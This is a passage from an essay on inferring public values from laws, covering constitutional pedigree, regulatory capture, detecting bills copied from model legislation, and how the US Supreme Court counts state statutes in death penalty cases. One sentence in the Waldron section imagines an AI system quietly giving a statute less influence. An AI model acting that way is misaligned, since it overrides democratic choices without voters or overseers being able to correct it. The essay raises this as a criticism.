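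A government's failure to keep a constitutional promise is evidence about the government, but not necessarily about the public. Versteeg found that constitutions matched popular values most closely in countries that failed to fulfil their constitutional promises. Drafters there may have written down what people wanted but did not have. An observer should not treat an unfulfilled clause as proof of official commitment, but should ask who drafted it and whether citizens had a real say. If they did, the clause may still be decent evidence of what they value.

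### Super-statutes

"Super-Statutes", a 2001 article by the legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, describes ordinary laws that gain the kind of influence constitutions normally have. A super-statute sets up a new framework of principles or institutions, wins lasting acceptance in public culture, and affects the law well beyond its own terms. It usually emerges from a long public debate and survives further debate after people have seen how it works. The article's examples include the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, the Civil Rights Act and the Endangered Species Act.

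Such laws can be better evidence than most constitutional clauses because they are easier to repeal. Congress could have weakened the Civil Rights Act by simple majority at any time, subject to the president's veto and the Senate's rules on ending debate. Instead, it extended the Act's ban on job discrimination to state and local government in 1972 and strengthened the Act's remedies in 1991.

Identifying super-statutes becomes circular when observers choose laws because they or judges admire them, since they will find only the values they started with. It is safer to count outcomes that opponents could have changed, such as failed attempts at repeal, later extensions, and support from governments of different parties. The Endangered Species Act does less well on this test than the Civil Rights Act because members of Congress have tried for decades to narrow it.

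### When pedigree and rank disagree

Chile's constitution has high rank but a poor democratic pedigree. Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote it and held a plebiscite on it in 1980 without an electoral register. Later governments amended it heavily, but it remains in force and still guarantees people a choice between public and private healthcare. In 2021 a freely elected Congress legalised same-sex marriage by ordinary statute. Someone who went by rank alone would treat the healthcare clause as a better guide to what Chileans value than the marriage statute.

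Chile's referendums have not settled the matter. In 2020, 78% of voters chose to replace the constitution, but in 2022 about 62% rejected the proposed draft, which had one of the longest lists of rights in the world. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 Chileans shortly before the 2022 vote. Most planned to reject the draft, but respondents tended to think that more rights were better. A vote on a whole constitution is therefore weak evidence about any one clause, and rejecting a new constitution does not mean endorsing the old one.

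Weighting laws by democratic pedigree alone can also mislead. In 1989 Congress banned flag burning by 380 votes to 38 in the House and 91 to 9 in the Senate, and polls suggested that most Americans agreed. The Supreme Court struck the law down the next year for violating the constitutional right to free speech. The statute was the better evidence of what most people wanted done to flag burners. But an observer who relied only on it would miss a more general commitment to protecting offensive speech, which Americans also held and had argued over for much longer.

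An observer trying to infer what the majority prefers should rely on pedigree and give rank little weight of its own, except where a supermajority acted recently. Rank deserves more weight when the observer is inferring considered judgment, provided that the people who adopted the provision debated it and later generations had a realistic chance to change it.

### Waldron's objection

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron would question whether anyone is entitled to assign these scores. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that reasonable people disagree about justice and rights, and about which procedures are fair. In his view, majority voting respects them as equals by giving each person's view the same weight, and a judge who overrules the result is another participant in the disagreement, despite claiming to stand above it. Someone who scores a hurried debate at 0.1 and an uneven distribution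 of seats at 0.7 seems to be in the same position as that judge.

Waldron's own argument offers a partial answer. In a 2006 article against judicial review, he limits it to societies whose democratic institutions are in reasonably good order, with a legislature elected by universal adult suffrage, so it gives no reason to take the Comstock Act or the Group Areas Act at face value. Some of the scoring also requires only counting who could vote. People who disagree about whether women should have had the vote in 1873, when the Comstock Act passed, can still agree that they did not have it and that a vote among men leaves the views of half the adults unknown.

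Counting can't settle whether the target population includes prisoners, foreign residents or 16-year-olds, or how much weight a long debate deserves, so observers have to decide. They could ask people with opposing politics to score the same laws independently. If one scorer gives the Comstock Act a weight of 0.1 and another gives it 0.3, the probability of majority support is 52% or 57%, and the disagreement hardly matters. If the scores lead to opposite conclusions about a law, observers should report both conclusions.

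The objection is much stronger once an AI system acts on the scores. If a system used by millions of people quietly gave a statute less influence, it would be doing what Waldron criticises judges for, and voters could not remove the scorer.

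## Testing a law for interest-group capture

The US Filled Milk Act of 1923 was passed more democratically than the Comstock Act, because by then women could vote and voters chose their senators directly. Dairy producers still got their ban on a cheaper competing product. To find captured laws, an observer has to look at what organised groups did between elections, and needs a rule for how much evidence is enough.

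### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, often on thin evidence. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

- an account of the public interest that is clear enough for others to prove wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the interest of the group that gained
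- evidence that the group set out to cause this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Evidence of a motive does not meet this standard. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, shows only what one interested observer expected.

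Neither an industry's motive nor its support proves that it captured a law, because regulation always makes some people richer and others poorer. Large American meatpackers had reasons to welcome federal inspection, which reassured foreign buyers, and in 1906 they persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for it. But Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had just disgusted the country with its account of the Chicago stockyards, and the public wanted inspection too. The decision to inspect meat is therefore good evidence of what Americans wanted, and much better evidence than the decision to make taxpayers pay. An observer should discount only the captured provisions of a law.

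New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the standard for capture exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede that even their best candidate, the board that once controlled entry to the US airline industry, may not fully meet it. That standard makes sense for someone who wants to abolish an agency, but an observer who is only deciding how much weight to give a law as evidence of values can discount it on suspicion, in proportion to the strength of that suspicion.

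In the earlier example, a ban had a likelihood ratio of 2.67 without lobbying and 1.17 with it. Suppose that lobbyists shape 40% of bills of this kind, whatever the public thinks of them, and the observer can't tell whether they shaped this one. The ban would pass with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76 if most people supported it, and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42 if they did not. The ratio is 1.81, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.6. The observer should then raise or lower the 40% based on evidence about the particular law.

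### Concentrated gains and spread-out costs

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often beat large ones. Everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law, including members who did nothing to get it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker when members have a lot at stake. Merrill (1997), in *Does Public Choice Theory Justify Judicial Activism After All?*, illustrates this with US quotas on imported sugar. The quotas cost American consumers more than $500 million a year, but this came to about two dollars each, so few would campaign against them, while growers gained thousands of dollars.

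The chance that such a quota passes depends little on what shoppers want, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Passage is stronger evidence of public support when a law benefits many people at the expense of a few well-organised groups. Suppose such a law would pass with probability 0.3 if most people supported it and 0.03 if they did not, because those groups could block anything without strong public backing. The ratio is 10, and passage raises the probability of majority support from 50% to 91%. The Sherman Antitrust Act, which took profits from cartels, may be an example, although some scholars suspect that interest groups shaped it too.

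Showing that a law benefits one group much more than others is not enough to show capture. Wheelchair users gain far more from ramps than anyone else does, and everybody pays for them, but many people who never use a ramp are glad that the law requires them. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page measured how unequal influence over US policy is in general, but showing that a particular law was captured requires evidence about that law.

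Organised groups are also good at stopping laws. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases in which firms weaken or remove rules that serve the public, and someone who reads only the surviving statutes will miss these cases. One remedy is to start from a list of problems that people wanted solved. The political scientist Sarah Binder and a team read more than 15,000 *New York Times* editorials and checked whether Congress had acted on the issues raised. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes a language model that did similar work for the Congress of 2019 to 2021 and found new laws on six of ten issues. Lobbying or honest disagreement may have blocked action on the other four.

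### Lobbying records

Lobbying records can show that a group acted. As cainhillier explains in the newsletter article *Feeling the Elephant*, a 1995 US law requires groups to report which lobbyists they used and what topics they discussed. The reports need not state which side a group was on. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use AI to infer these positions from the reports. Their poster, *Understanding Lobbying Strategies*, outlines the method, which combines a language model with a second model that learns from the network of groups and bills. Some states record positions directly, and the *CHORUS* dataset contains more than 13 million such records, on bills in 17 state legislatures over 25 years.

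With such data, an observer can see who was on each side. If growers, shops and consumer groups all supported a food bill, capture is less likely than if only the growers did. A group's silence is harder to interpret, because it may not have had the money to campaign. Merrill guesses that a serious campaign to change a law costs at least $2 million in Congress and $250,000 in the courts, and thinks most consumer and taxpayer groups cannot raise even the smaller sum. So even if no consumer group opposed the sugar quotas, consumers may still have disliked them.

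*Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) tries to recognise lobbied bills from their text alone, and its classifier reached 88% accuracy on the most heavily lobbied US bills. The classifier may partly be recognising subjects that attract lobbyists, such as tax. Even a correctly identified bill may not be a product of capture, because lobbyists sometimes work for bills that would have passed without them.

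### Exemptions that fit a few firms

An exemption for one company is stronger evidence of capture, because voters rarely have opinions about one company's liabilities. The packaging company Crown Cork & Seal faced asbestos claims because of a merger in the 1960s, and its supporters promoted a bill in state after state to shield it. The company is not based in Michigan, but Joe Haveman sponsored the bill there. Haveman considered the bill fair but told reporters, "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it."

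An observer can count the firms that qualify for an exemption and compare them with those that would qualify if it followed the law's stated purpose. If a pollution law exempts factories that opened between March and June 1987, and only two did, the dates need an explanation. An exemption for small businesses, by contrast, may cover millions of firms and reflect a common belief that paperwork burdens small firms more than large ones.

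### Text copied from model bills

Interest groups also write bills for legislators to copy. The best-known source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators. ALEC (2026) reports approving 74 model policies at that year's annual meeting.

In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published "Copy, Paste, Legislate", which searched nearly a million bills for text from interest groups' model bills. Reporters gathered more than 2,100 models from the groups' websites, news stories and interviews. A program reduced each word to its root, then compared a model with a bill only if the two shared a keyword, such as "guns", and at least one string of six words. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the length of the longest string they shared and on how many strings of at least five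 and at least ten words they shared.

The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more, and found at least 10,000 copied bills from an eight-year period, of which more than 2,100 became law. In its account of the method, the Center for Public Integrity estimates that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were probably copies. The program could not find bills that borrowed an idea but reworded it, or bills copied from model bills that groups kept private.

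In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) compared about 500,000 state bills using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The algorithm finds the best-matching passage in two texts. It adds points for matching words and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, so a copied passage still scores well if someone changes "article 6" to "article 80". They compared each bill with the 500 most similar ones. About 43,000 of the roughly 225 million resulting matches scored above 1,000.

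Many low-scoring matches are false, because unrelated bills share a lot of legal language. The words "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly" can produce a match on their own. Linder and colleagues therefore reduce the score of any match that resembles many others:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 random matches)

A raw score of 100 falls to 30 if the average similarity is 0.7, but only to 90 if it is 0.1. The scores were tested on 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had sorted into tables by policy. Pairs that scored well above 100 usually came from the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored lower. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills share a policy, but a low score is poor evidence that they don't.

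A law that really was copied from a model bill may still be what voters want. The 2019 investigation found model bills that required sex offenders to register, made it easier for soldiers to vote and banned smoking at work. An LSE post (2015) reports that Oklahoma took whole passages of a 2011 self-defence law from an ALEC model, but this does not show what Oklahomans thought of the law. Copying helps to establish who acted and with what intent, but showing that the law shifted away from public wishes requires separate evidence.

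Arizona's legislators drew on model bills as they extended school vouchers from disabled children to all students. Voters supplied some evidence of capture in 2018, when they rejected the final expansion by 65% to 35%. An observer should also avoid counting state laws as independent evidence when several states have copied one model.

### Matching by meaning

Language models can find copies that word matching misses. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) applies both methods to documents that advise schools about AI. It counts shared strings of five, eight and ten words, and uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to compare their meanings. It treats a similarity of at least 0.80 as a close paraphrase and at least 0.98 as a verbatim copy. Neither method shows who copied whom, so anyone applying them to bills would also need dates and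 drafts.

Earlier work had to train models for the purpose. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) used 4,721 pairs of legislative passages that people had sorted into five classes. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues compared lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches. They had no list of true links, so they checked their results against retweets and disclosed meetings. Given a real link and a false one, their best method would rank the real one higher about 77% of the time. A match can mean that a lobbyist persuaded a politician or that the two already agreed.

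Recent work on AI legislation has similar limits. The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties group, compared AI bills with model bills. According to Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, journalists had linked six state bills to a model that the software company Workday reportedly promoted, and the comparison added a seventh, from Oklahoma. A civil rights group's model bill was the basis for a federal bill and shared substantial language with 11 others, so looking only for model bills from businesses would give a one-sided picture.

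*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, which covers more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. Two states can define "artificial intelligence" in the same words and regulate it in opposite ways.

### The Copyright Term Extension Act

In October 1998 the US Congress extended copyright by 20 years. Copyright would now last until 70 years after the death of an individual author, and generally for 95 years from publication for a company's work. The extension covered existing works as well as new ones. Disney's first Mickey Mouse films, which anyone could have used from 2004, stayed protected until 2024.

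Critics of the extension based their account of the public interest on the Constitution, which lets Congress grant copyrights to promote progress. Royalties in the distant future hardly encourage anyone to write. Suppose an author lives for 30 years after finishing a book that earns the same amount every year. At 7% interest, extending the copyright from 80 years to 100 raises the book's initial value by about 0.3%. Seventeen economists, including Milton Friedman, made a similar argument to the Supreme Court. The extension also covered existing books, which it could not have encouraged anyone to write.

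The evidence of action and intent is also strong. Disney lobbied for the bill and gave money to most of its early sponsors. Restaurant owners, whose allies in Congress could have obstructed the bill, got a separate section that let most bars and restaurants play radio and television without paying songwriters.

But there were serious arguments for the act. In 1993 the European Union had adopted a term of life plus 70 years, and it denied the extra time to works from countries that gave less. By matching Europe, Congress could secure 20 more years of European royalties for Americans. People were also living longer and having children later, so the old term might no longer support an author's children and grandchildren. And owners who kept their rights had more reason to restore old films. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) the Supreme Court upheld the act 7–2. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting,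 replied that American and European terms would still differ for many works, and that only about 2% of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old had any commercial value.

Carpenter and Moss's standard doesn't clearly establish whether this law was captured, because reasonable people can accept the defenders' account of the public interest. But even if Congress only wanted to match Europe and the law is good policy, it may reveal almost nothing about public opinion, because few voters followed the bill and both houses passed it without recording individual votes. Suppose it would have passed with probability 0.9 if most Americans supported it and 0.75 if they did not. The ratio is 1.2, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.19 if a comparable law without lobbying would have a ratio of 2.67.

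### Easterbrook and Macey on interest-group statutes

Two legal scholars proposed different ways for courts to read interest-group statutes. Frank Easterbrook argued in 1984 that courts should treat such a statute like a contract, enforcing the deal as written and no further. Jonathan Macey argued in 1986 that they should read statutes by their stated public purpose. Elhauge explains why Macey's approach might limit capture in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991). Groups and legislators would have to admit to a selfish purpose in public or risk losing the benefit in court.

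Easterbrook and Macey were advising judges, but their approaches also suggest different discounts when inferring values from law. If the copyright act was a contract between industries, its exact terms keep whatever small weight they already had, but the act supports no inference about broader values. It is like Dworkin's mistaken statute, which still governs the cases it covers but has no "gravitational force", meaning that it gives no reason to decide other cases the same way.

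Macey's approach gives weight to a law's stated purpose, and to each provision only to the extent that it serves that purpose. Legislators defend a law with reasons they expect the public to accept, so those reasons are evidence of public values even when the legislators are insincere. The weights in this table are invented.

| Claim about Americans in 1998 | Easterbrook's discount | Macey's discount |
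|---|---|---|
| They wanted existing copyrights to last 20 years longer | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| They wanted restaurants to play the radio without paying | 0.2 | 0 |
| They wanted creators and their families to benefit from creative work | 0 | 0.7 |

Macey's discount works well on laws with misleading names. A chain of cancer hospitals and a conservative think tank paid for focus groups to test the name "Right to Try" for a bill that would give dying patients access to unapproved drugs. Patients could already apply for such drugs, and the regulator approved more than 90% of requests. The name is decent evidence of what people value, because its promoters tested it on them, but the bill's details are much weaker evidence.

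A stated purpose shows that people like an aim, but not what they would give up for it. Nearly everyone favours transparency, but the Asbestos Transparency Act, an ALEC model bill that became law in 12 states, made people dying of asbestos-related cancer apply to a trust fund before they could sue. Easterbrook's discount is safer when the stated purpose is this vague or the evidence of a deal is strong. Macey's is more useful when nobody can tell whether there was a deal, and Macey doubted that judges could usually tell.

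### Elhauge's objection

Elhauge accepted that interest groups have a great deal of influence, but objected that nobody can call it excessive without first deciding how much they should have. Suppose a racist majority mildly wants a law that oppresses a minority. The minority has far more at stake, so it organises better and blocks the law. Its influence is out of proportion to its numbers, but few people would call this capture. Economists often reserve the word for laws that reduce total wealth. Elhauge replied that these economists have then already judged the law by its economic effects, so talking about influence adds nothing.

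Carpenter and Moss want critics of a law to state their view of the public interest openly, so that others can attack it. This makes the argument more honest but largely concedes Elhauge's point. Merrill's reply to Elhauge addressed a separate question, whether courts are harder to capture than legislatures.

Someone estimating majority preference has a better answer, because they don't need to decide how much influence anyone should have. They need only the law's likelihood ratio, which is factual, though often hard to estimate. In Elhauge's example, the failure of the oppressive law is very weak evidence that the majority opposed it, since the minority would probably have blocked it anyway. The estimator should discount that failure even though the outcome was just, and should also discount laws that admirable groups won by lobbying.

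This objection, like Tribe's to Ely, still applies to estimates of considered judgment, because someone has to decide which lobbying informed the debate and which distorted it. A doctors' association that warns legislators about unlicensed clinics may do both, for example.

### Evasion

If interest groups know about the test, they will try to avoid triggering it. Copied text is the easiest sign to remove, since a language model can reword a bill in seconds. Matching by meaning would catch many of these rewordings, but it would also flag more unrelated bills.

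Groups can hide their involvement too. One lawyer testified for the asbestos bill in at least 13 states while co-chairing an ALEC task force and working as a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The bill's Colorado sponsor told reporters he had not known about the lawyer's work for the Chamber.

A group's gains from a law are harder to hide than other signs of capture, because a group that gives up its gain has no reason to lobby. Asking who benefits is therefore likely to remain useful longest, but it is also the question most likely to cast suspicion on laws that people want. Opponents of a popular law could also exploit the capture test by publishing the law's text as their own "model bill" so that an observer discounts the law. Checking dates and counting only model bills from groups that stood to gain would defeat the simplest version of this trick.

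In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had a language model decide which bills mattered to a company and draft letters asking the bills' sponsors for changes. Today's models are far more capable. Cheap lobbying could help scattered groups, such as sugar buyers, afford a campaign for the first time. It could also send legislators large numbers of letters that no constituent wrote, making their votes a worse guide to public opinion. Nay warns that if AI systems start to influence law in ways that do not directly extend human intentions, law could become less useful for aligning them.

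ProMarket notes that there is no agreed measure of capture and that few qualified auditors could apply one without bias. An industry with thousands of dollars per member at stake would have good reason to influence the auditors as well as lawmakers, so auditors should publish the evidence behind each weight and disclose who pays them.

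## Comparing the laws of different jurisdictions

A state's legislators may ban a product because they gave in to a lobby. This explanation is less likely if forty states with different industries and governing parties ban it, since lobbying would have had to succeed in all forty. A value that appears in many independent legal systems is therefore less likely to be an accident of one legislature. Checking one source against others whose errors have different causes is called triangulation, and it can reveal an unusual law even if nobody has found out who lobbied for it.

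### Posner and Sunstein's argument

Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, two American law professors, applied this reasoning to courts in the 2006 article "The Law of Other States". American state courts routinely consult each other's decisions, but the US Supreme Court had caused an uproar by citing foreign law. Posner and Sunstein defended both practices with Condorcet's jury theorem, treating each state as a voter.

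They attached three conditions to comparing states' laws. First, the states must have faced a similar question. Desert states restrict lawn watering and rainy states don't, but this doesn't show that their residents value lawns differently. Second, each law must express a sound judgment, which a dictator's decree or a captured statute may not. Third, the states must have judged independently.

The first and third conditions are hard to meet together. The countries most like Australia include New Zealand, Canada and Britain, whose lawmakers read one another's statutes. Countries that have never borrowed from Australia tend to differ from it in many ways.

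Rosenkranz, in *Condorcet and the Constitution*, objected that the framers of the US Constitution knew Condorcet's ideas and rejected many of them, and that other states' laws address subtly different questions from those before an American court. Posner and Sunstein (2007), in *On Learning from Others*, replied that Condorcet's influence on the framers has no bearing on whether the theorem gives courts a reason to consult foreign law. That reply does not address the second objection, which also matters when inferring values. For example, a state that abolishes the death penalty because appeals cost too much has not decided that executions are wrong.

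Judges' decisions also fit the third condition poorly. Stearns, in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking*, argues that the theorem has little role where judges deliberate together and expect their rulings to set precedents, because policy concerns then shape their decisions. The theorem suits trial courts and civil-law courts (those in the continental European tradition) better. Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of Many Minds*, examine how the argument changes when earlier courts influence later ones.

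### How copying weakens the evidence

Suppose an observer wants to know whether most people in a region support a ban. As in the earlier example, a legislature that decides for itself passes the ban with probability 0.8 if most people support it and 0.3 if they do not. One state passes it. Half the time, a second state copies the first without thinking, and otherwise it decides for itself.

The second state will then have the ban with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if most people support it, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if they do not. Its ban has a likelihood ratio of only 1.38, compared with 2.67 for an independent state. But if the second state has no ban, it must have decided for itself, so the lack of a ban is as strong evidence as it would be from an independent state. The probabilities of having no ban are 0.1 and 0.35, which give the same ratio of 0.29 as for an independent state.

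Observers rarely know who copied whom this precisely. A formula that survey statisticians use for people sampled in clusters, such as households, gives a rough correction:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of jurisdictions, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The effective number is the number of independent jurisdictions that would give an equally precise average.

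With 50 states and an average correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent jurisdictions is 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 3. Adding jurisdictions hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 3.3 here. Reducing the correlation helps much more. Eight jurisdictions with a correlation of 0.05 count as nearly 6, so they are better evidence than the 50 states.

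The correction greatly lowers the odds. If all 50 states had the ban and were independent, the observer would raise 2.67 to the 50th power and get odds of about 2 × 10²¹ to 1. Raising 2.67 to the power of the effective number instead gives about 23 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the errors in states' laws, meaning their departures from public opinion, rather than between the laws themselves. Every state bans murder because people everywhere abhor it, so this agreement is not evidence of copying. To estimate ρ, an observer needs subjects on which surveys already show what people think, and can then check whether laws that differ from opinion tend to differ in the same direction across states. Without such data, the value of 0.3 is a guess, and the observer should try several values.

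### Why laws resemble each other

Empires spread laws among people who had no say in them. In 1860 the British rulers of India made "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" a crime, and colonial governments later used similar wording in Malaya, Kenya and elsewhere. An observer who counts each of these laws separately mostly counts the views of Victorian officials repeatedly.

Treaties also produce matching laws. Nearly every country restricts cannabis, but a 1961 United Nations convention requires its members to do so. Countries may have joined the convention because of popular values or to please more powerful governments. Model codes have the same effect. For example, every US state has adopted at least part of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales and other business transactions.

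Financial pressure can also lead jurisdictions to adopt the same law. In 1984 the US Congress threatened to withhold highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. The resulting 50 laws are not much better evidence of people's values than the one vote in Congress. Even without pressure, legislators imitate each other. The political scientist Jack Walker found in 1969 that American states tended to follow leading states in their own region.

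Anthropologists have faced this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in hundreds of societies and Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had inherited or borrowed their customs. One response was to sample societies far apart in place and culture. George Murdock and Douglas White published a standard sample of 186 societies in 1969.

An observer of laws can pick one jurisdiction from each legal tradition, or average within each tradition before comparing traditions. It also helps to look at what a jurisdiction did once it was free to choose. Singapore inherited a colonial ban on sex between men. Its parliament debated the ban and kept it in 2007, then repealed it in 2022. Both decisions are better evidence of Singaporeans' values than the colonial law, although Singapore's ruling party faces little electoral competition.

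### "Evolving standards of decency"

The US Supreme Court has counted statutes to infer Americans' values in death penalty cases since the 1970s, so these cases are a long-running practical test of the idea. The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1958 Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that its meaning must come from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". The justices look for those standards mainly in legislation, and then apply their own judgment.

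In *Coker v. Georgia* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty for raping an adult woman. Only Georgia allowed the penalty, and at least nine in ten Georgia juries had declined to impose it. This evidence was more one-sided than in later cases.

In 1989, the US Supreme Court refused to bar the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Only two states with the death penalty exempted them at the time. The Court reversed itself in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002, Justia), which listed 16 more states that had passed exemptions since 1989. That made 18 of the 38 states with the death penalty, and the other 12 states had no death penalty.

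Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, thought the number of states mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". No state had gone back to allowing these executions. He added that laws against crime are far more popular than laws protecting violent criminals. This is a good argument in terms of likelihood ratios. A legislator who votes to spare murderers risks losing the next election, so an exemption is unlikely to pass without public support.

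Stevens also looked beyond statutes. The Texas legislature had unanimously passed an exemption in 2001, but the governor vetoed it over a procedural flaw and said that Texas did not execute such people. A simple count would record Texas as a state without an exemption. Among the states that still allowed these executions, only five had executed someone with a known IQ below 70 since 1989. In a footnote, Stevens cited polls, religious groups and disapproval abroad as further but not decisive support.

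Chief Justice William Rehnquist would have relied only on legislation and jury verdicts. He noted that nobody had produced comprehensive statistics on how juries treated defendants with intellectual disabilities, and that none of the 27 polls before the Court came with an explanation of how respondents were chosen. He gave foreign opinion no weight because the Court was looking for an American consensus.

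### Scalia's objections

Scalia (2002), dissenting in *Atkins v. Virginia*, denied that state laws showed a consensus against executing intellectually disabled people. Of the 38 states with the death penalty, 18 (47%) had restricted such executions, and he argued that less than half could not be a consensus. Only seven of the 18 banned them all. The other 11 exempted only people convicted, or whose crimes took place, after the law took effect. Scalia inferred that these states preferred one tolerable policy to another and were not morally revolted by the executions. This point is weaker than it looks, because legislators often apply new sentencing rules only to future cases to avoid reopening old ones.

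Scalia's reply on the direction of change is stronger. Fourteen years earlier, every death penalty state had allowed these executions, so any change had to be towards banning them, unless a state quickly undid its own reform. The exemptions were on average only 6.8 years old. He also quoted Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's warning about trends. Executions had stopped in 1968, so someone in 1972 might have wrongly concluded that Americans had rejected the death penalty altogether.

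The lack of repeals is stronger evidence that the exemptions are popular if legislators would often have repealed unpopular ones. Eighteen states averaging 6.8 years each give about 122 state-years. Suppose a popular exemption has a 0.2% chance of repeal each year and an unpopular one 2%. The probability of no repeals is then 78% if the exemptions are popular and 8.5% if they are not, a ratio of about 9. If legislators are slower to act and an unpopular exemption has only a 0.5% chance of repeal each year, the ratio is 1.4. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the states as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

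Neither side paid much attention to whether the states had acted independently. Stevens explained that states began to act after Georgia executed Jerome Bowden, who had an IQ of 65, and after the Court's 1989 decision drew attention to the issue. These events may have changed people's minds across the country, but they may also have led legislators to copy one another. If the correlation between states is 0.3, 38 states provide about as much information as 3 independent ones, far too few to distinguish 47% support from 60%.

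### Counting states that have no death penalty

Three years later, in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. It counted 30 states against the practice, again split between 18 that exempted juveniles and 12 that had no death penalty. Only five states had changed their position since 1989, but the majority said the direction of change was still consistent. It attributed the slower pace to the 12 death penalty states that had already exempted juveniles by 1989.

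Scalia objected to counting the 12 states without a death penalty because they had decided that nobody should be executed, and so had never considered whether young offenders deserve special treatment. He compared counting them to including Old Order Amish, who shun much modern technology, in a consumer poll about electric cars.

Whether to count the 12 states depends on the claim. They are relevant to the claim that Americans oppose executing 17-year-olds, because someone who opposes all executions opposes these too, but almost irrelevant to the claim that Americans think 17-year-olds deserve less punishment than adults. Including them gives 30 of 50 states, or 60%, and leaving them out gives 47%.

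In *Roper v. Simmons*, the Supreme Court majority called foreign opinion "respected and significant confirmation" of its conclusion, since the United States was the only country that still officially allowed the juvenile death penalty. O'Connor, who dissented, accepted that foreign law could confirm an American consensus but saw no such consensus. Scalia rejected foreign law altogether, writing that acknowledging foreign approval "has no place in the legal opinion of this Court" (Death Penalty Information Center, *Featured Supreme Court Opinions*). He also accused the majority of selectively ignoring foreign law on subjects such as abortion, where most countries were then stricter than the United States.

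Counting countries overstates how much independent evidence the foreign laws provided, because almost all of the countries had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which forbids executing people for crimes they committed as children. Some countries had banned the practice long before the convention, and their laws are better evidence.

### The statute that everyone missed

In June 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that states could not execute people for raping a child if the victim survived. According to Baptist Press, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that 36 states and the federal government had the death penalty, but only six of those states authorised it for this crime and the federal government did not.

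The part about the federal government was wrong. Congress had authorised the death penalty for members of the military who rape a child in 2006, and President George W. Bush had put the provision into effect in 2007. The Washington Times (2008) reported that a military law blog run by a Marine Corps reserve colonel pointed out the mistake. The Justice Department apologised for missing the law. CBS News' *High Court Won't Revisit Child Rape Case* confirms that nobody involved in the case had taken the law into account.

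Louisiana asked for a rehearing and argued that the 2006 law showed the direction of public sentiment. A law professor quoted by Death Penalty News (2008) answered that military law had long allowed death sentences for raping adults or children, and that Congress had only made child rape a separate category. Like the medical marijuana rider, the provision was a small part of a much larger bill. It deserves little weight as evidence of what Americans want for civilians, but the Court should have known about it.

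In October the justices voted seven to two against rehearing the case. The order in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) added a footnote about military law and stated that the military penalty "does not affect our reasoning or conclusions". Scalia voted against rehearing for a different reason. According to Fox News' *Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Death Penalty for Child Rapists*, he thought the new evidence destroyed the supposed consensus but was irrelevant because the majority had really followed its own preferences.

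The direction of change also posed a problem for the majority. Louisiana passed its law in 1995, and the other five states followed by 2007. If a steady trend counted in *Atkins*, it should have counted here, though it involved only six states rather than 18. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, added that some legislators may have wanted such laws but held back because they read *Coker* as forbidding them. If so, the absence of a law in 30 states was weak evidence that their residents opposed one. Florida authorised the penalty in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024, partly to invite the Court to overrule its decision.

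These cases cannot show how accurate the method is, because the justices never checked their counts against a reliable measure of opinion. The justices also apply their own judgment as a final step, so it is hard to know whether a different count would have changed any result. An observer can avoid this second problem by keeping personal approval out of the estimate.

### Which jurisdictions to admit

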